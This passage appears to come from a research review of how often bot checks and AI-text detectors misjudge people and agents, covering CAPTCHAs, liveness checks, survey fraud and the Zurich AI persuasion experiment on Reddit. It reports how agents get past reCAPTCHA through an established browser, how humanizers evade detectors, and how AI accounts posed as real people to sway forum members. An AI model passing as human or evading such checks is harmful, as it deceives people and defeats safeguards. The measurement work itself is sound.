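In Wang and colleagues' data, the clearest sign of an agent was a pointer that jumped straight to its target, but some people don't use a pointer. Blind people who use a screen reader, which reads a page aloud, usually navigate with the keyboard, as do many people who can't control a mouse. Phone users tap the screen. Password managers and autofill can enter a whole field at once. Claude usually did much the same in the experiment, and three other agents pasted their text.

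A well-designed detector could learn that these patterns are normal for people, but only if its training data included enough examples. A sample of 56 people has about a one in three chance of containing nobody from a group that makes up 2% of the population. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Choudhary and colleagues report separate error rates for people who use assistive technology.

A low overall false positive rate could hide a high rate for one group of visitors. If 2% of a site's human visitors navigate by keyboard and the detector flags half of them, they add only one percentage point to the overall rate. The owner might consider the overall rate acceptable without knowing how often keyboard users are flagged.

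People who protect their privacy may have similar trouble. On the decoy sites in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, settings meant to hide automation often made agents easier to detect, because they made the browser report inconsistent details about itself. A privacy extension that disguises some properties of a person's browser could create the same inconsistencies. One agent stood out because its browser refused most permission requests, such as those for notifications or sensor access, which a cautious person might refuse too. People who use a virtual private network (VPN) often share a data centre's address with strangers, so a site that treats such an address as strong evidence of an agent will also suspect them.

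These similarities explain how a detector could mistake such people for agents, but not how often it does. To find out, a site could recruit people who use screen readers, keyboard navigation, VPNs and privacy extensions, ask them to complete ordinary tasks, and publish a false positive rate for each group. According to the rule of three, showing that a group's rate is below 1% would require the site to test about 300 independent people from that group and mistake none of them for agents.

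### Agents in a person's own browser

More and more AI assistants work inside their user's own browser. A site then sees the user's IP address, computer and cookies, but an agent is doing the clicking. In *Broken Gates*, Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues (2026) measured how Google's widely used reCAPTCHA v3 judges such sessions. The service shows no puzzle. It scores each session from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning "more likely human", and sites accept scores above 0.5 unless they choose another threshold.

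Four agents tried to log in to a test page, with 20 attempts in each set-up. When they used the browsers supplied with their own software, reCAPTCHA v3 scored every session 0.1 and rejected it. When the same agents used an established Chrome browser with a history of ordinary use, reCAPTCHA accepted 18 to 20 of the 20 attempts, with scores of 0.7 to 1. The remaining attempts failed because the agent did not finish logging in.

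Ousat and colleagues then repeated the test with two agents and four language models, making 100 attempts with each combination. The combinations completed between 55% and 99% of their logins, and every completed login scored at least 0.9. So a better model made the agent better at filling in the form but didn't affect whether it passed as human. In this experiment, the score depended more on the browser's history than on who was operating it.

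The same dependence on browsing history could hurt people. The agents also scored 0.1 in Chrome's private browsing mode, which starts without the user's cookies and history. An identical agent passed in the established browser, so the missing history must account for much of the difference. A person who browses privately or regularly clears cookies might lose the same advantage, but the published results cover only agents and do not show how low such a person would score.

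Whether reCAPTCHA v3 was wrong to accept the agents depends on whether an assistant acting for its user counts as human. Sometimes neither "human" nor "agent" describes a whole session. Arkose Labs, which sells bot detection, monitored an education company's online exams for two weeks and identified about 15,000 sessions involving agents. Students attempted more than 1,200 exams in browsers with built-in agents. Some students answered part of an exam themselves, gave control to the agent for the hard questions, and then took it back.

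In nearly 29% of those exams, Arkose Labs found anomalies such as answers that arrived faster than anyone could have read the questions. It had no independent record of who answered what, so these figures are not error rates. But they show why one verdict per visitor is sometimes too coarse. The exam company needs to know who answered each question, and it can't learn that from a detector that correctly reports "human and agent" for the whole session.

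### CAPTCHAs

Most sites that use a CAPTCHA service no longer begin with a puzzle. Ousat and colleagues examined the front pages of about 350,000 popular websites and found one of four major services on 35,786 of them. reCAPTCHA v3, which scores visitors without showing them a puzzle, accounted for 67%, and the older reCAPTCHA v2, which can show a grid of pictures, accounted for 25%. Cloudflare's Turnstile, which mostly checks the browser in the background, accounted for 5%, and hCaptcha, which sets picture puzzles, for 3%. The true number of sites using these services is higher, because many put the checks only on login or checkout pages.

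Two experiments from 2026 measured how often machines get past websites' bot checks. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* tested the six agents in 16 configurations of models and settings. Ousat and colleagues also tested seven commercial services that solve CAPTCHAs for a fee, making 100 attempts at each type of CAPTCHA that each service supported.

| Defence | Agent configurations that got through | Success rate of solving services |
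|---|---|---|
| Anubis (makes the visitor's computer do a calculation) | 16 of 16 | Not tested |
| Cloudflare Turnstile | 14 of 16 | 100% |
| Cloudflare's free bot blocking | 13 of 16 | Not tested |
| reCAPTCHA v3 | 10 of 16 | 0–63%, average 23% |
| Prosopo (shows a puzzle to suspicious visitors) | 4 of 16 | Not tested |
| reCAPTCHA v2 | Not tested | 100% |
| hCaptcha, easy | Not tested | 100% |
| hCaptcha, hard | Not tested | 58% and 100% |

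Three configurations, all using either OpenClaw or Claude for Chrome, passed every defence. The middle column counts configurations that succeeded, some only after the researchers changed the instructions, so 14 of 16 doesn't mean 88% of attempts would succeed. Anubis let every agent through but stopped all three simple scrapers. It can make mass visits more expensive, but it doesn't test whether a visitor is human.

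Some of the solving services took close to a minute or longer per puzzle. Ousat and colleagues think this may mean that a hired person was solving it or that a real browser was involved. If a person solved it, the CAPTCHA would have wrongly classified the visitor that submitted the answer as human, even though a human did complete the puzzle.

Agents sometimes fail for reasons unrelated to detection. In Ousat and colleagues' tests, Perplexity's Comet scored zero because it declined every attempt under its safety policy, so its score doesn't measure the strength of the defences. Manus also scored zero on every defence, but it often found the check and began to interact with it before failing to complete it.

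The two experiments also produced different results for Browser Use, an open-source agent. It passed reCAPTCHA v3 on the decoy sites with its usual settings, but in Ousat and colleagues' tests it failed all 20 attempts in its default browser. The network, test site and software version may all have differed, and Google can change its scoring at any time. A pass rate therefore applies only to the agent and site tested, at the time of the test. Newer models have since surpassed those both teams used, so agents may now do better on the puzzles they failed.

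The error rate for people should include those who give up as well as those who answer wrongly. Ousat and colleagues say that friction at this step measurably drives users away, which is one reason CAPTCHA providers have turned to silent scores. The researchers who visited the decoy sites passed every check, but this is weak evidence of usability because they were experts who had built the sites and had good reason to persist.

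The damage also depends on how many people face a puzzle. The site in the earlier example has 99,000 human visitors and 1,000 agents, and its classifier flags 1,980 people and 950 agents. Suppose the owner sends each flagged visitor a puzzle instead of blocking them. If one in ten of the flagged people fails or gives up, the site loses 198 human visitors.

| Agents that pass the puzzle | People turned away | Agents turned away | Share of those turned away who are people |
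|---|---|---|---|
| None | 198 | 950 | 17% |
| Half | 198 | 475 | 29% |
| All | 198 | 0 | 100% |

The puzzle reduces the false positive rate from 2% to 0.2%, a large improvement over blocking everyone the classifier flags. But if agents always pass, the site turns away 198 people and no agents, so it would make fewer mistakes by letting everyone in. The 100% success rates of the solving services suggest that some sites may already be close to this situation when operators are willing to pay for those services. The puzzle would still be useful against cheaper bots that can't solve it.

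The average is again misleading for disabled people, because they may have more trouble at both stages. If a classifier flagged half the visitors who navigate by keyboard, and half of those flagged couldn't complete the puzzle, the site would turn away 25% of its keyboard users, more than 100 times its average rate of 0.2%. These numbers are invented, but the two rates multiply on any site that combines a behavioural check with a puzzle that depends on sight or precise movement.

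An audio version can help blind visitors, but not those who are also deaf. Ousat and colleagues cite research in which software passed audio challenges too, which gives site owners a reason to make them harder, even though some visitors have no other way through. Silent scores avoid the puzzle, but a person wrongly given a low score then has nothing to solve and can't correct the mistake unless the site offers another route, such as a code sent by email.

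### Liveness checks

Social networks and other companies are also asking people to show their faces. In July 2026, Meta responded to scammers' use of generative AI by announcing a Facebook badge that relies on selfies, according to Smith (2026) in *Meta launches new Facebook Verified badge for actual, real humans*. Landymore (2026) reports in *Google Now Asking For Users' Video Selfies to Verify Their Identities* that Google has begun asking people for a video selfie that they can use to sign back in to their accounts. Liveness checks can also use a finger or a voice, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Explaining liveness detection*.

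X added its own check in October 2026. *X adds liveness check to counter bots* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that X sends it to accounts whose activity suggests a bot. Users can pass by submitting a selfie video or using Face ID or Touch ID, Apple's face and fingerprint recognition. X also plans to accept a wave of the hand in front of the camera. The check is compulsory for flagged accounts, according to MediaPost's *X Asks Flagged Accounts To Prove Their 'Liveness'* (2026).

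Most of the accounts that receive such a check could belong to people. That would be true if X's detector were no more precise than the best one in the DartPost experiment would be on a site where 5% of accounts are bots. The number of people who lose their accounts by mistake would then depend on how many can't or won't complete the check.

Real people can fail these checks too. *Liveness*, a help page from Sumsub, which provides such checks, lists poor lighting and a badly positioned face among the most common reasons for rejecting a selfie. Users can try again, which should correct many of these mistakes. But Sumsub also tells people to move their heads in a circle, which some disabled people can't do, and X's plan to ask users to wave would exclude others. Touch ID may help someone who can't use a camera, if they own a device that has it.

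Other people may never start the check because their camera is broken, they ignore the message, or they refuse to send a video of their face to a social network. If X counts every unanswered check as a sign of a bot, it can't distinguish these people from automated accounts that have no face to record.

Manual review can reduce the harm. Check, a payroll software provider, lets its partners request a staff review when a camera problem or an accessibility constraint prevents an employer from completing its liveness check. The reviewers may ask for more documents, and the request waits in the normal support queue. Disabled people can get through this way, but they may have to wait longer and reveal more about themselves than other people do.

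The international standard for testing this technology, ISO/IEC 30107, defines one error rate as the share of fakes, such as masks or photographs, that a system accepts as a living person, and another as the share of genuine attempts that it rejects. Neither rate measures how often X misjudges whether an account is a bot. A system could reject every fake face and still approve an automated account, because the account's owner can pass the check in person and then let software carry on posting.

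The rejection rate in a laboratory can also be lower than the share of real users who fail, because it leaves out those who never attempt the check. Results will probably differ depending on what a company uses the liveness check for. AWS's *Amazon Rekognition Face Liveness* suggests using one before a password change or a money transfer, when people have a strong reason to finish. Someone reading posts on X has less reason to complete a check that interrupts them.

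X could estimate roughly how often its liveness check wrongly locks people out. Hutchinson reports that X already uses an outside company to verify some users' identity documents. X could send the check to a random sample of those users and count everyone who fails or does not respond. The estimate might be too low for X as a whole, because people who have already shown the company their passports are probably more willing than most to send it a selfie.

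## How often written text is attributed to the wrong kind of author

Someone reading a product review, a job application or an email often has only the words to go on, whereas a website can examine a visitor's browser and mouse movements. The best commercial AI-text detectors (classifiers that estimate whether a language model wrote a text) now wrongly flag fewer than 1% of texts that people wrote without AI help, if the texts are a few hundred words long. They can miss a much larger share of AI text, especially when a model rewrites human work or imitates a particular author. Without a detector, most people do little better than guessing, although some heavy chatbot users are very good at recognizing AI text.

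The fact that a model wrote a text is weak evidence that an agent posted it. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) studied 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy. In 2025, 56% of applicants submitted at least one essay that GPTZero, a commercial detector, attributed to AI. The applicants were people, so a website that treated AI text as proof of a bot would have misjudged that 56%.

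### How the detectors work

Early detectors measure how predictable the wording is. A language model reads the text and gives each word $w_i$ a probability based on the words before it. Perplexity summarises these probabilities for a text of $n$ words:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right).$$

A perplexity of 20 means that, on average, the next word was as hard for the model to predict as a choice among 20 equally likely words. Language models usually generate probable words, so their writing tends to have low perplexity. Some detectors also use "burstiness", which *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) measured as variation in sentence length. Neither measure is good evidence of AI authorship by itself, because people also write predictably when they use common words or follow a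 standard format.

Some newer methods compare the probabilities that different language models give the same text. Others are classifiers trained on large collections of human and AI writing. Epoch AI, a research organisation, says that Pangram and Originality.ai are trained classifiers and that GPTZero relies on perplexity and burstiness. Pangram's maker says it reduces false positives through "hard-negative mining", which is finding human texts that the classifier mislabels as AI and training it on them.

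How often a detector mistakes human writing for AI text can depend heavily on its method. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 publicly available detectors on manuscripts that non-native English speakers had sent to an editing company between 2018 and 2022. The four detectors based on simple word statistics flagged at least 99.8% of the manuscripts as AI. Binoculars, which compares two language models, flagged almost none. Park and colleagues used the default settings, and a stricter threshold would have reduced the highest false positive rates.

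### False positives on writing from before ChatGPT

Researchers can measure false positives fairly cleanly with old texts, because hardly anyone used a language model to write before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Isley and colleagues had applications from 2020, 2021 and 2022 that were written before the release, each with at least five essays of about 250 to 500 words. GPTZero and Pangram can label an essay "AI", "human" or "mixed", and GPTZero also reports its confidence. The ranges in the table cover all three years.

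| What counts as a flag | Essays wrongly flagged | Applicants with at least one wrongly flagged essay |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero: "AI", high confidence | 0.1–0.3% | 0.5–1.4% |
| GPTZero: "AI", any confidence | 0.3–0.4% | 1.3–1.8% |
| GPTZero: "AI" or "mixed", high confidence | 0.6–1.0% | 2.9–4.3% |
| GPTZero: "AI" or "mixed", any confidence | 1.0–1.6% | 4.7–6.8% |
| Pangram: "AI" | 0.0–0.1% | 0.2–0.5% |
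| Pangram: "AI" or "mixed" | 1.4–2.8% | 6.3–11.9% |

Pangram has the lowest false positive rate in the table if only "AI" verdicts count as flags, and the highest if "mixed" verdicts count too. A university that punished any use of AI would have reason to count both, but it would then wrongly suspect up to one applicant in eight. The 2022 rates may be slightly too high, because the deadline fell the day after ChatGPT's release and a few applicants could have used it.

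Detectors wrongly flag a larger share of applicants than of essays because each applicant submits several essays. If a detector wrongly flags a share $f$ of essays, and its mistakes are independent, it flags at least one of an applicant's five essays with probability $1-(1-f)^5$. For Pangram's 1.4% rate for 2020, this gives 6.8%, close to the measured 6.3%. Most of the mistakes therefore seem to have affected different applicants, rather than a few with an unusual style. The same arithmetic applies to anyone whose writing is checked often, such as a student who submits 40 assignments.

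The reliability of a flag also depends on what share of the essays AI wrote. In 2025, GPTZero labelled 29% of the essays "AI" with high confidence. If it still wrongly flagged no more than 0.3% of human essays, at most about one flag in 100 was wrong. If AI had written only 1% of the essays and GPTZero had caught them all, a 0.3% error rate on human essays would have made nearly one flag in four wrong.

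Other tests of commercial detectors found similarly low false positive rates. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) used 1,992 passages from before 2020, including news, blogs, reviews, novels and résumés. Epoch AI tested June 2026 versions of detectors on 495 passages of about 500 words by 99 established authors. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) and *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) used scientific abstracts.

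| Human texts | GPTZero | Originality.ai | Pangram |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,992 everyday passages (Jabarian and Imas, threshold 0.5) | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 495 passages by established authors (Epoch AI) | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| 306 abstracts from 2013–2015 (Karr and colleagues) | 0% | Not tested | 0% |
| 5,000 abstracts from 2009–2018 (Nakajima and Mizuno) | Not tested | Not tested | 0.02% |

Sixteen of Originality.ai's 19 mistakes in Epoch AI's test were on fiction, where its false positive rate was 10%.

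By the rule of three, a detector that makes no mistakes on 495 independent passages could still have a true error rate as high as 0.6%. Epoch AI took five passages from each author, so the passages may not be independent, and counting the 99 authors instead raises the limit to about 3%. Old published texts may also be unusually easy to classify, because the detectors' makers could have used some of them as training examples of human writing. Admissions essays are private, so the low rates that Isley and colleagues found are more convincing.

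### Short texts

Many social media posts and reviews are much shorter than an admissions essay, so a detector has less evidence. Jabarian and Imas tested reviews of fewer than 50 words. GPTZero wrongly flagged about 3% of the human-written ones as AI, and Pangram about 2%. GPTZero missed between 1% and 20% of the AI-written ones, depending on the model and the type of review, and Pangram missed up to 7%. Originality.ai gave no score for some of the short passages.

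These rates seem to reflect thresholds that Jabarian and Imas chose to balance the two kinds of mistake on their own test passages. The best threshold for Pangram was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and above 0.99 for résumés. A website that doesn't know which of its reviews are AI-written couldn't tune a detector this way. At a threshold of 0.5, Pangram flagged no human-written passages as AI, whatever their length, so its false positives on short reviews probably came from lowering the threshold to catch more AI text.

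GPTZero's false positive rate was 0.7% at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, because it gave nearly every passage a score close to 0 or 1. Jabarian and Imas also considered an institution that allows a false positive rate of at most 0.5%. GPTZero could meet that limit only by missing all the AI text, while Pangram missed less than 0.5% of it.

### New models, rewriting and imitation

The share of AI text that detectors miss depends on which model wrote it and what the user asked for. The first four rows below come from Jabarian and Imas, again at a threshold of 0.5. The others come from Epoch AI, which used Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For the imitations, Epoch AI gave the model five passages by a real author and asked for a new piece in the same style.

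| AI text | Missed by GPTZero | Missed by Originality.ai | Missed by Pangram |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.3% | 16% | 1.3% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.9% | 37% | 2.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.9% | 19% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.5% | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| 2026 models, simple request | 1% | 0.3% | 0% |
| 2026 models, imitating an author | 11% | 18% | 10% |
| 2026 models, imitating a scientist | 24% | 29% | 25% |

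Text from newer models is not always harder to detect. The detectors caught nearly everything the 2026 models wrote when simply asked for a story or a blog post. They did worst on scientific writing, where Pangram missed 48% of Gemini's imitations of scientists.

Nakajima and Mizuno found much higher miss rates with the same version of Pangram. They had 23 models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba reduce human abstracts to their main points and write new abstracts from those points. Pangram's miss rate ranged from 6.5% for GPT-5 to 79.8% for Muse-Glimmer, a Meta model. Its perfect score on Epoch AI's simple requests must therefore depend a lot on the task. An AI rewrite of a technical summary may keep more of the original wording and leave less room for the model's usual style.

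To find out why some models evade detection, Nakajima and Mizuno trained their own detectors and set each to flag 1% of human abstracts. A detector trained on a model's own rewrites typically caught 99.9% of them. Detectors trained on earlier models from the same company usually worked too, but they caught only 27% of GPT-5's rewrites and 4% of Muse-Glimmer's. These two models also differed most in vocabulary from their nearest predecessors. A new model can therefore make a good detector nearly useless as soon as it is released, and the detector's false positive rate would not reveal the problem.

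Detectors retrained only on new models miss text from older ones. Those trained on OpenAI's three latest models caught no more than 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites. Flagging an abstract if any of the 23 detectors did caught nearly all the AI text but wrongly flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. That figure would have been about 21% if the detectors' mistakes had been independent. A single detector trained on a mixture of all the models wrongly flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts, but it missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. On 30 September 2026, Pangram's maker retired the version used in these tests, so its successor may perform differently.

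Some people also use "humanizers", which rewrite AI text to evade detectors. Jabarian and Imas tested one called StealthGPT. Across combinations of model and genre, Pangram missed at most 5% of the rewritten passages, while GPTZero missed 26% to 77%. A year later, Karr and colleagues tried Undetectable AI on scientific abstracts, and both detectors missed more than 96% of the rewritten abstracts. The two studies used different humanizers, texts and detector versions, so the failure of one humanizer is not evidence that another will fail.

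### Human writing that a model has polished

Detectors often flag text that a person wrote and a model then revised. Karr and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash the abstracts from 2013–2015 and asked it to improve the prose and make it sound more human. Pangram flagged none of the originals but 64% of the revised versions, and GPTZero flagged 38% of the revised versions.

These flags are mistakes only if the person still counts as the author. The instructions allowed more than grammar corrections, so the results don't show what happens to someone who only fixes spelling. They still mean that an honest author who asks a chatbot to polish a paragraph can be more likely to be flagged than someone who generates the whole text and runs it through a good humanizer.

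False positives are also hard to measure on recent writing, because it is often unclear whether the authors used AI. Among published abstracts from 2023–2025, which Karr and colleagues had not altered, Pangram flagged 15% and GPTZero 9%. Pangram's rate was 2% in chemistry and 27% in theology. Theologians may have used AI more than chemists, or the detector may handle their prose worse, and the scores alone don't show which.

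### Unequal false positives

The best-known finding about unfair detection dates from the first months after ChatGPT's release. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors on essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and on essays by American eighth-graders. The detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of the TOEFL essays as AI-written, according to *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (2026), and almost none of the American ones.

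The likely cause was predictable wording. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), which includes the study as a chapter, describes a test of this explanation. The detectors flagged fewer of the TOEFL essays after the researchers had ChatGPT make the word choices sound more native, and more of the American essays after ChatGPT simplified the word choices. ChatGPT had altered both sets of essays, but the detectors responded mainly to how simple the words were.

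Later results are mixed. Isley and colleagues found no evidence that international applicants, or people who had taken an English test, were wrongly flagged more often. But GPTZero probably flagged only a few dozen of the people who applied before ChatGPT, too few to rule out a modest difference. Applicants to a competitive American master's programme also tend to write good English. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Stowe and colleagues in which 16 detection systems more often labelled essays by English learners as AI. It also warns that comparing groups of writers can overlook the conditions they wrote in. People taking a timed exam may write more simply than people working at home, whatever their first language.

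Park and colleagues avoided that problem by comparing each manuscript with a version that a native speaker had edited, so that only the English differed. Editing reduced the false positive rate of a trained classifier called MAGE from 17% to 8%, but raised that of Fast-DetectGPT, which uses word probabilities, from 25% to 32%. Better English therefore doesn't reliably protect non-native writers from being mistaken for AI. The study tested freely available detectors, and its results don't apply directly to GPTZero or Pangram.

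Some autistic people report that others mistake their writing for AI, and Chambers and Kelley tested whether an AI detector makes the same mistake. They collected 59,947 Reddit posts, one per user, from 13 forums for autistic people and 12 general forums with similar personal stories. The detector flagged 1.9% of the posts from the autism forums and 1.5% of the others. The autism posts were shorter, and the detector flagged short posts more often, so Chambers and Kelley repeated the test on about 33,000 posts cut to exactly 300 words. The detector then flagged 1.7% of the posts from the autism forums and 1.2% of the others.

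The difference was statistically significant but amounts to four or five extra flags per 1,000 posts. Perplexity does not explain it, since the two groups' scores were about the same. Some people in the autism forums were not autistic and some in the general forums were, which would tend to make the measured gap smaller than the true one. The posts also ran from 2010 to 2024, and some of the later ones may really have been AI text.

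The main limitation is the detector, which OpenAI released in 2019 to recognise text from GPT-2, so a gap in its results doesn't show that today's commercial detectors have one. Its results are also puzzling, because what appears to be the same detector flagged 93% of the manuscripts tested by Park and colleagues and 95% of Jabarian and Imas's human passages. Genre seems unlikely to explain all of this, since Jabarian and Imas also used informal writing. Someone may have read the detector's "real" and "fake" scores the wrong way round.

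Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, argues that better engineering can't remove false accusations. The argument uses the total variation distance $D$ between the texts a particular student might write and the texts an AI might produce. It is 1 if the two never overlap and 0 if they are identical. Any detector that sees only one text, with recall $r$ and a false positive rate $f$ for that student, must satisfy

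$$f \ge r - D.$$

If $D$ is 0.9 for some student, a detector that catches 95% of AI texts will wrongly flag at least 5% of that student's work. The detector can't make an exception for the student because it has no information about how they normally write. The bound is correct, but it doesn't show how many students have a $D$ that low. The admissions results suggest that few do when the essays are several hundred words long. The bound doesn't apply to an examiner who compares the text with the student's earlier drafts.

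### How well people judge a text

For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid nine native English speakers to judge nonfiction articles of fewer than 1,000 words. Half the articles came from publications such as the *New York Times*, and half from a language model given the same headlines. Five of the readers often used language models to write or edit, and the other four used them only for other tasks or not at all.

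| Readers | AI articles caught | Human articles wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Four with little or no experience of AI writing | 57% | 52% |
| Five frequent users | 93% | 3–4% |

The inexperienced readers were nearly as likely to flag a human article as an AI one, yet they rated their confidence at 4.0 out of 5. If AI wrote 5% of the articles on a website, an article flagged by one of these readers would have about a 5.5% chance of being AI-written, barely higher than an article picked at random. If one of the frequent users flagged it, the chance would be about 60%.

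Inexperienced readers treated any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI. Frequent chatbot users looked for words that AI overuses, such as "testament" and "crucial", and for formulaic structures and vaguely optimistic endings. They judged 300 articles, including some by Claude and OpenAI's o1-pro. By majority vote, they missed one of the 150 AI articles and wrongly flagged none of the 150 human ones.

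Five people are not enough to show that using chatbots often makes someone good at recognizing AI-written text. Russell and colleagues found one excellent reader in their first group and then recruited four more with a similar background. All four did well on the same articles, but other frequent users may not. Each of the five wrongly flagged between 1% and 12% of the human-written articles as AI-written.

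Their skill also didn't always carry over to new models. One reader who relied heavily on typical AI vocabulary, and had never used Claude, mistook 30% of the human articles for AI writing in the round that included Claude's articles. Another relied too much on informality as a sign of human writing, caught only 17% of o1-pro's articles, and missed all of those written to sound human.

Professional experience with a type of text doesn't seem to be enough to reliably tell whether AI wrote it. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to rate how likely it was that AI had written each of up to 100 essays. Given one AI essay and one human essay, the officers would have rated the AI essay as more likely to be AI-written about 70% of the time, counting ties as half. Their ratings imply that they leaned towards "AI" for roughly a third of the human essays. The study treated GPTZero's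 labels as correct, so the officers may have been right in a few of the cases where they disagreed with it. But with an error rate anywhere near a third, admissions officers would wrongly suspect far more applicants than either detector did.

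## What each mistake costs and who pays

An error rate doesn't measure how much damage the errors do. A university that wrongly suspects an applicant may deny that person a place, while a website that lets in one extra agent may never notice. In general, false accusations harm fewer people than agents that pass as human, but they harm each person more. Fraud is the main exception, because a single victim can lose their savings.

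### Fake answers in surveys and polls

Researchers and pollsters often buy survey answers from online panels, whose members earn small payments. For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that posed as a panel member with an invented age, income, education and party, and kept a record of its earlier answers. The agent was tested on 20 attention checks, which are questions meant to catch careless people and simple bots. It took each one 300 times and failed ten of the 6,000 attempts. When a question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, the agent always typed 17. It also declined 97.7% of tasks that are easy for a language model but hard for most people, such as quoting the US Constitution exactly.

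Westwood then calculated how many such agents it would take to distort the result of each of seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, which had 1,599 respondents on average. Between 10 and 52 agents, all favouring the candidate who was behind, would have changed who was ahead. Between 55 and 97 would have moved the new result outside the poll's margin of error. So few agents would have been enough because the leads were small. In a poll of 1,600 people, a one-point lead is 16 people, so 17 extra answers for the other candidate reverse it.

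Agents used only to collect the payment would do much less damage to such a poll. Without political instructions, Westwood's agents preferred the Democrat for president in 2028 by 18 points. If they made up 1% of respondents in an otherwise tied poll, they would create a gap of about 0.2 points. When instructed to favour the Democrats, they preferred the Democrat by 98 points, and the same 1% would create a gap of about one point. The instructed agents still reported their original party, which would make the manipulation harder to spot.

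This calculation shows what could happen, not that someone has manipulated a poll. An attacker would also need panel accounts, and the pollster would have to select them. Westwood expects polls that recruit people by random phone number or postal address to be largely immune. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that the experiment shows only that an agent can complete a survey once given a link. They argue that it would be harder to keep a panel account for months while the panel compares its devices and behaviour with everyone else's. They also complain that nobody can check the results because Westwood withheld the agent's code. One of them works for the research platform Prolific, and another used to advise it. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply.

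Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), two of whom also co-wrote the reply, recruited 5,200 respondents through ten platforms for *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*. An automated check flagged 11–16% of respondents on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and no more than 1% on any other platform. The flagged answers looked more like the work of old scripted bots than of AI agents. Differences between platforms in how carefully people answered affected data quality several times more than agents did.

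Prolific made the check and paid for the study. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the check caught all 125 surveys that AI systems completed in a trial and flagged none of the 124 that people completed. Westwood points to Prolific's financial stake and says that outside researchers can't test the check. Because the check flags at most 1% of respondents, it can't be wrongly flagging much more than 1% of human respondents, but the low rate doesn't show how many agents it misses.

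*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Chen, Urminsky and colleagues, 2026) found that between 6% and 41% of participants failed its AI tests, depending on which of seven platforms they came from. The tests also wrongly failed 2.4% of people who took them in person. If that rate held online and the tests caught every agent, agents would make up about 4% of respondents on the best platform and 40% on the worst. But people may answer more carefully in person than in paid surveys at home. If the tests wrongly failed 6% of people online, the best platform might have had no agents.

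Even if agents are rare on most panels today, they are now cheap enough to make cheating profitable. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, had nine agents complete a survey that had paid people £0.75, about a dollar. Three agents ran on the researchers' own computer and cost only electricity, two cost about five cents per survey, three cost 50 to 60 cents, and Manus cost $1.81. The payment would therefore have exceeded the running costs of eight of the nine, before counting hardware, setup time and the trouble of obtaining accounts. Rilla and colleagues conclude that current prevalence is a poor guide to future risk.

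Researchers lose money to these mistakes because they pay for worthless answers. The mistakes also harm everyone who relies on the results, usually without their knowing it. Each reader who sees a false lead in one poll loses very little, even if thousands see it.

### Undisclosed agents in a debate

On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. In April 2025, its moderators told members that researchers from the University of Zurich had been testing whether AI could change members' views. The Decoder reports that the researchers' accounts posted 1,783 AI-written comments over four months. According to the moderators' post, *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), the AI posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. Another language model inferred the age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics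 of the people the AI was arguing with from their earlier posts.

Reddit's spam filters eventually "shadowbanned" 21 of the experiment's 34 accounts, according to Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*. A shadowban hides an account's posts without telling its owner. The filters missed the other 13 accounts, or 38%, and the 21 they caught may have posted for some time first. The moderators learned of the experiment only because the researchers told them.

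Members awarded the accounts 137 deltas, about one for every 13 comments. A delta is the forum's marker for a comment that changed someone's view. The deltas are better evidence of influence than Westwood's calculation, since real people were responding to agents they took for human. But a delta shows only what someone acknowledged at the time, not whether the new opinion lasted or whether a human's comment would have had the same effect.

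The university and the forum disagreed about the harm. The university's ethics commission formally warned the lead researcher and promised stricter reviews, but described the risks as minimal and the findings as important. The moderators replied that experiments on a community affect the community as well as individuals. They said they would have refused permission, and that the researchers had switched to personalised arguments without consulting the ethics commission. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the information scientist Casey Fiesler calls the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asks whether the forum can still do its job if members no longer trust that they are talking to people.

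Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. A data protection official told SWI swissinfo.ch that she was concerned about the apparent profiling of users. The researchers decided not to publish.

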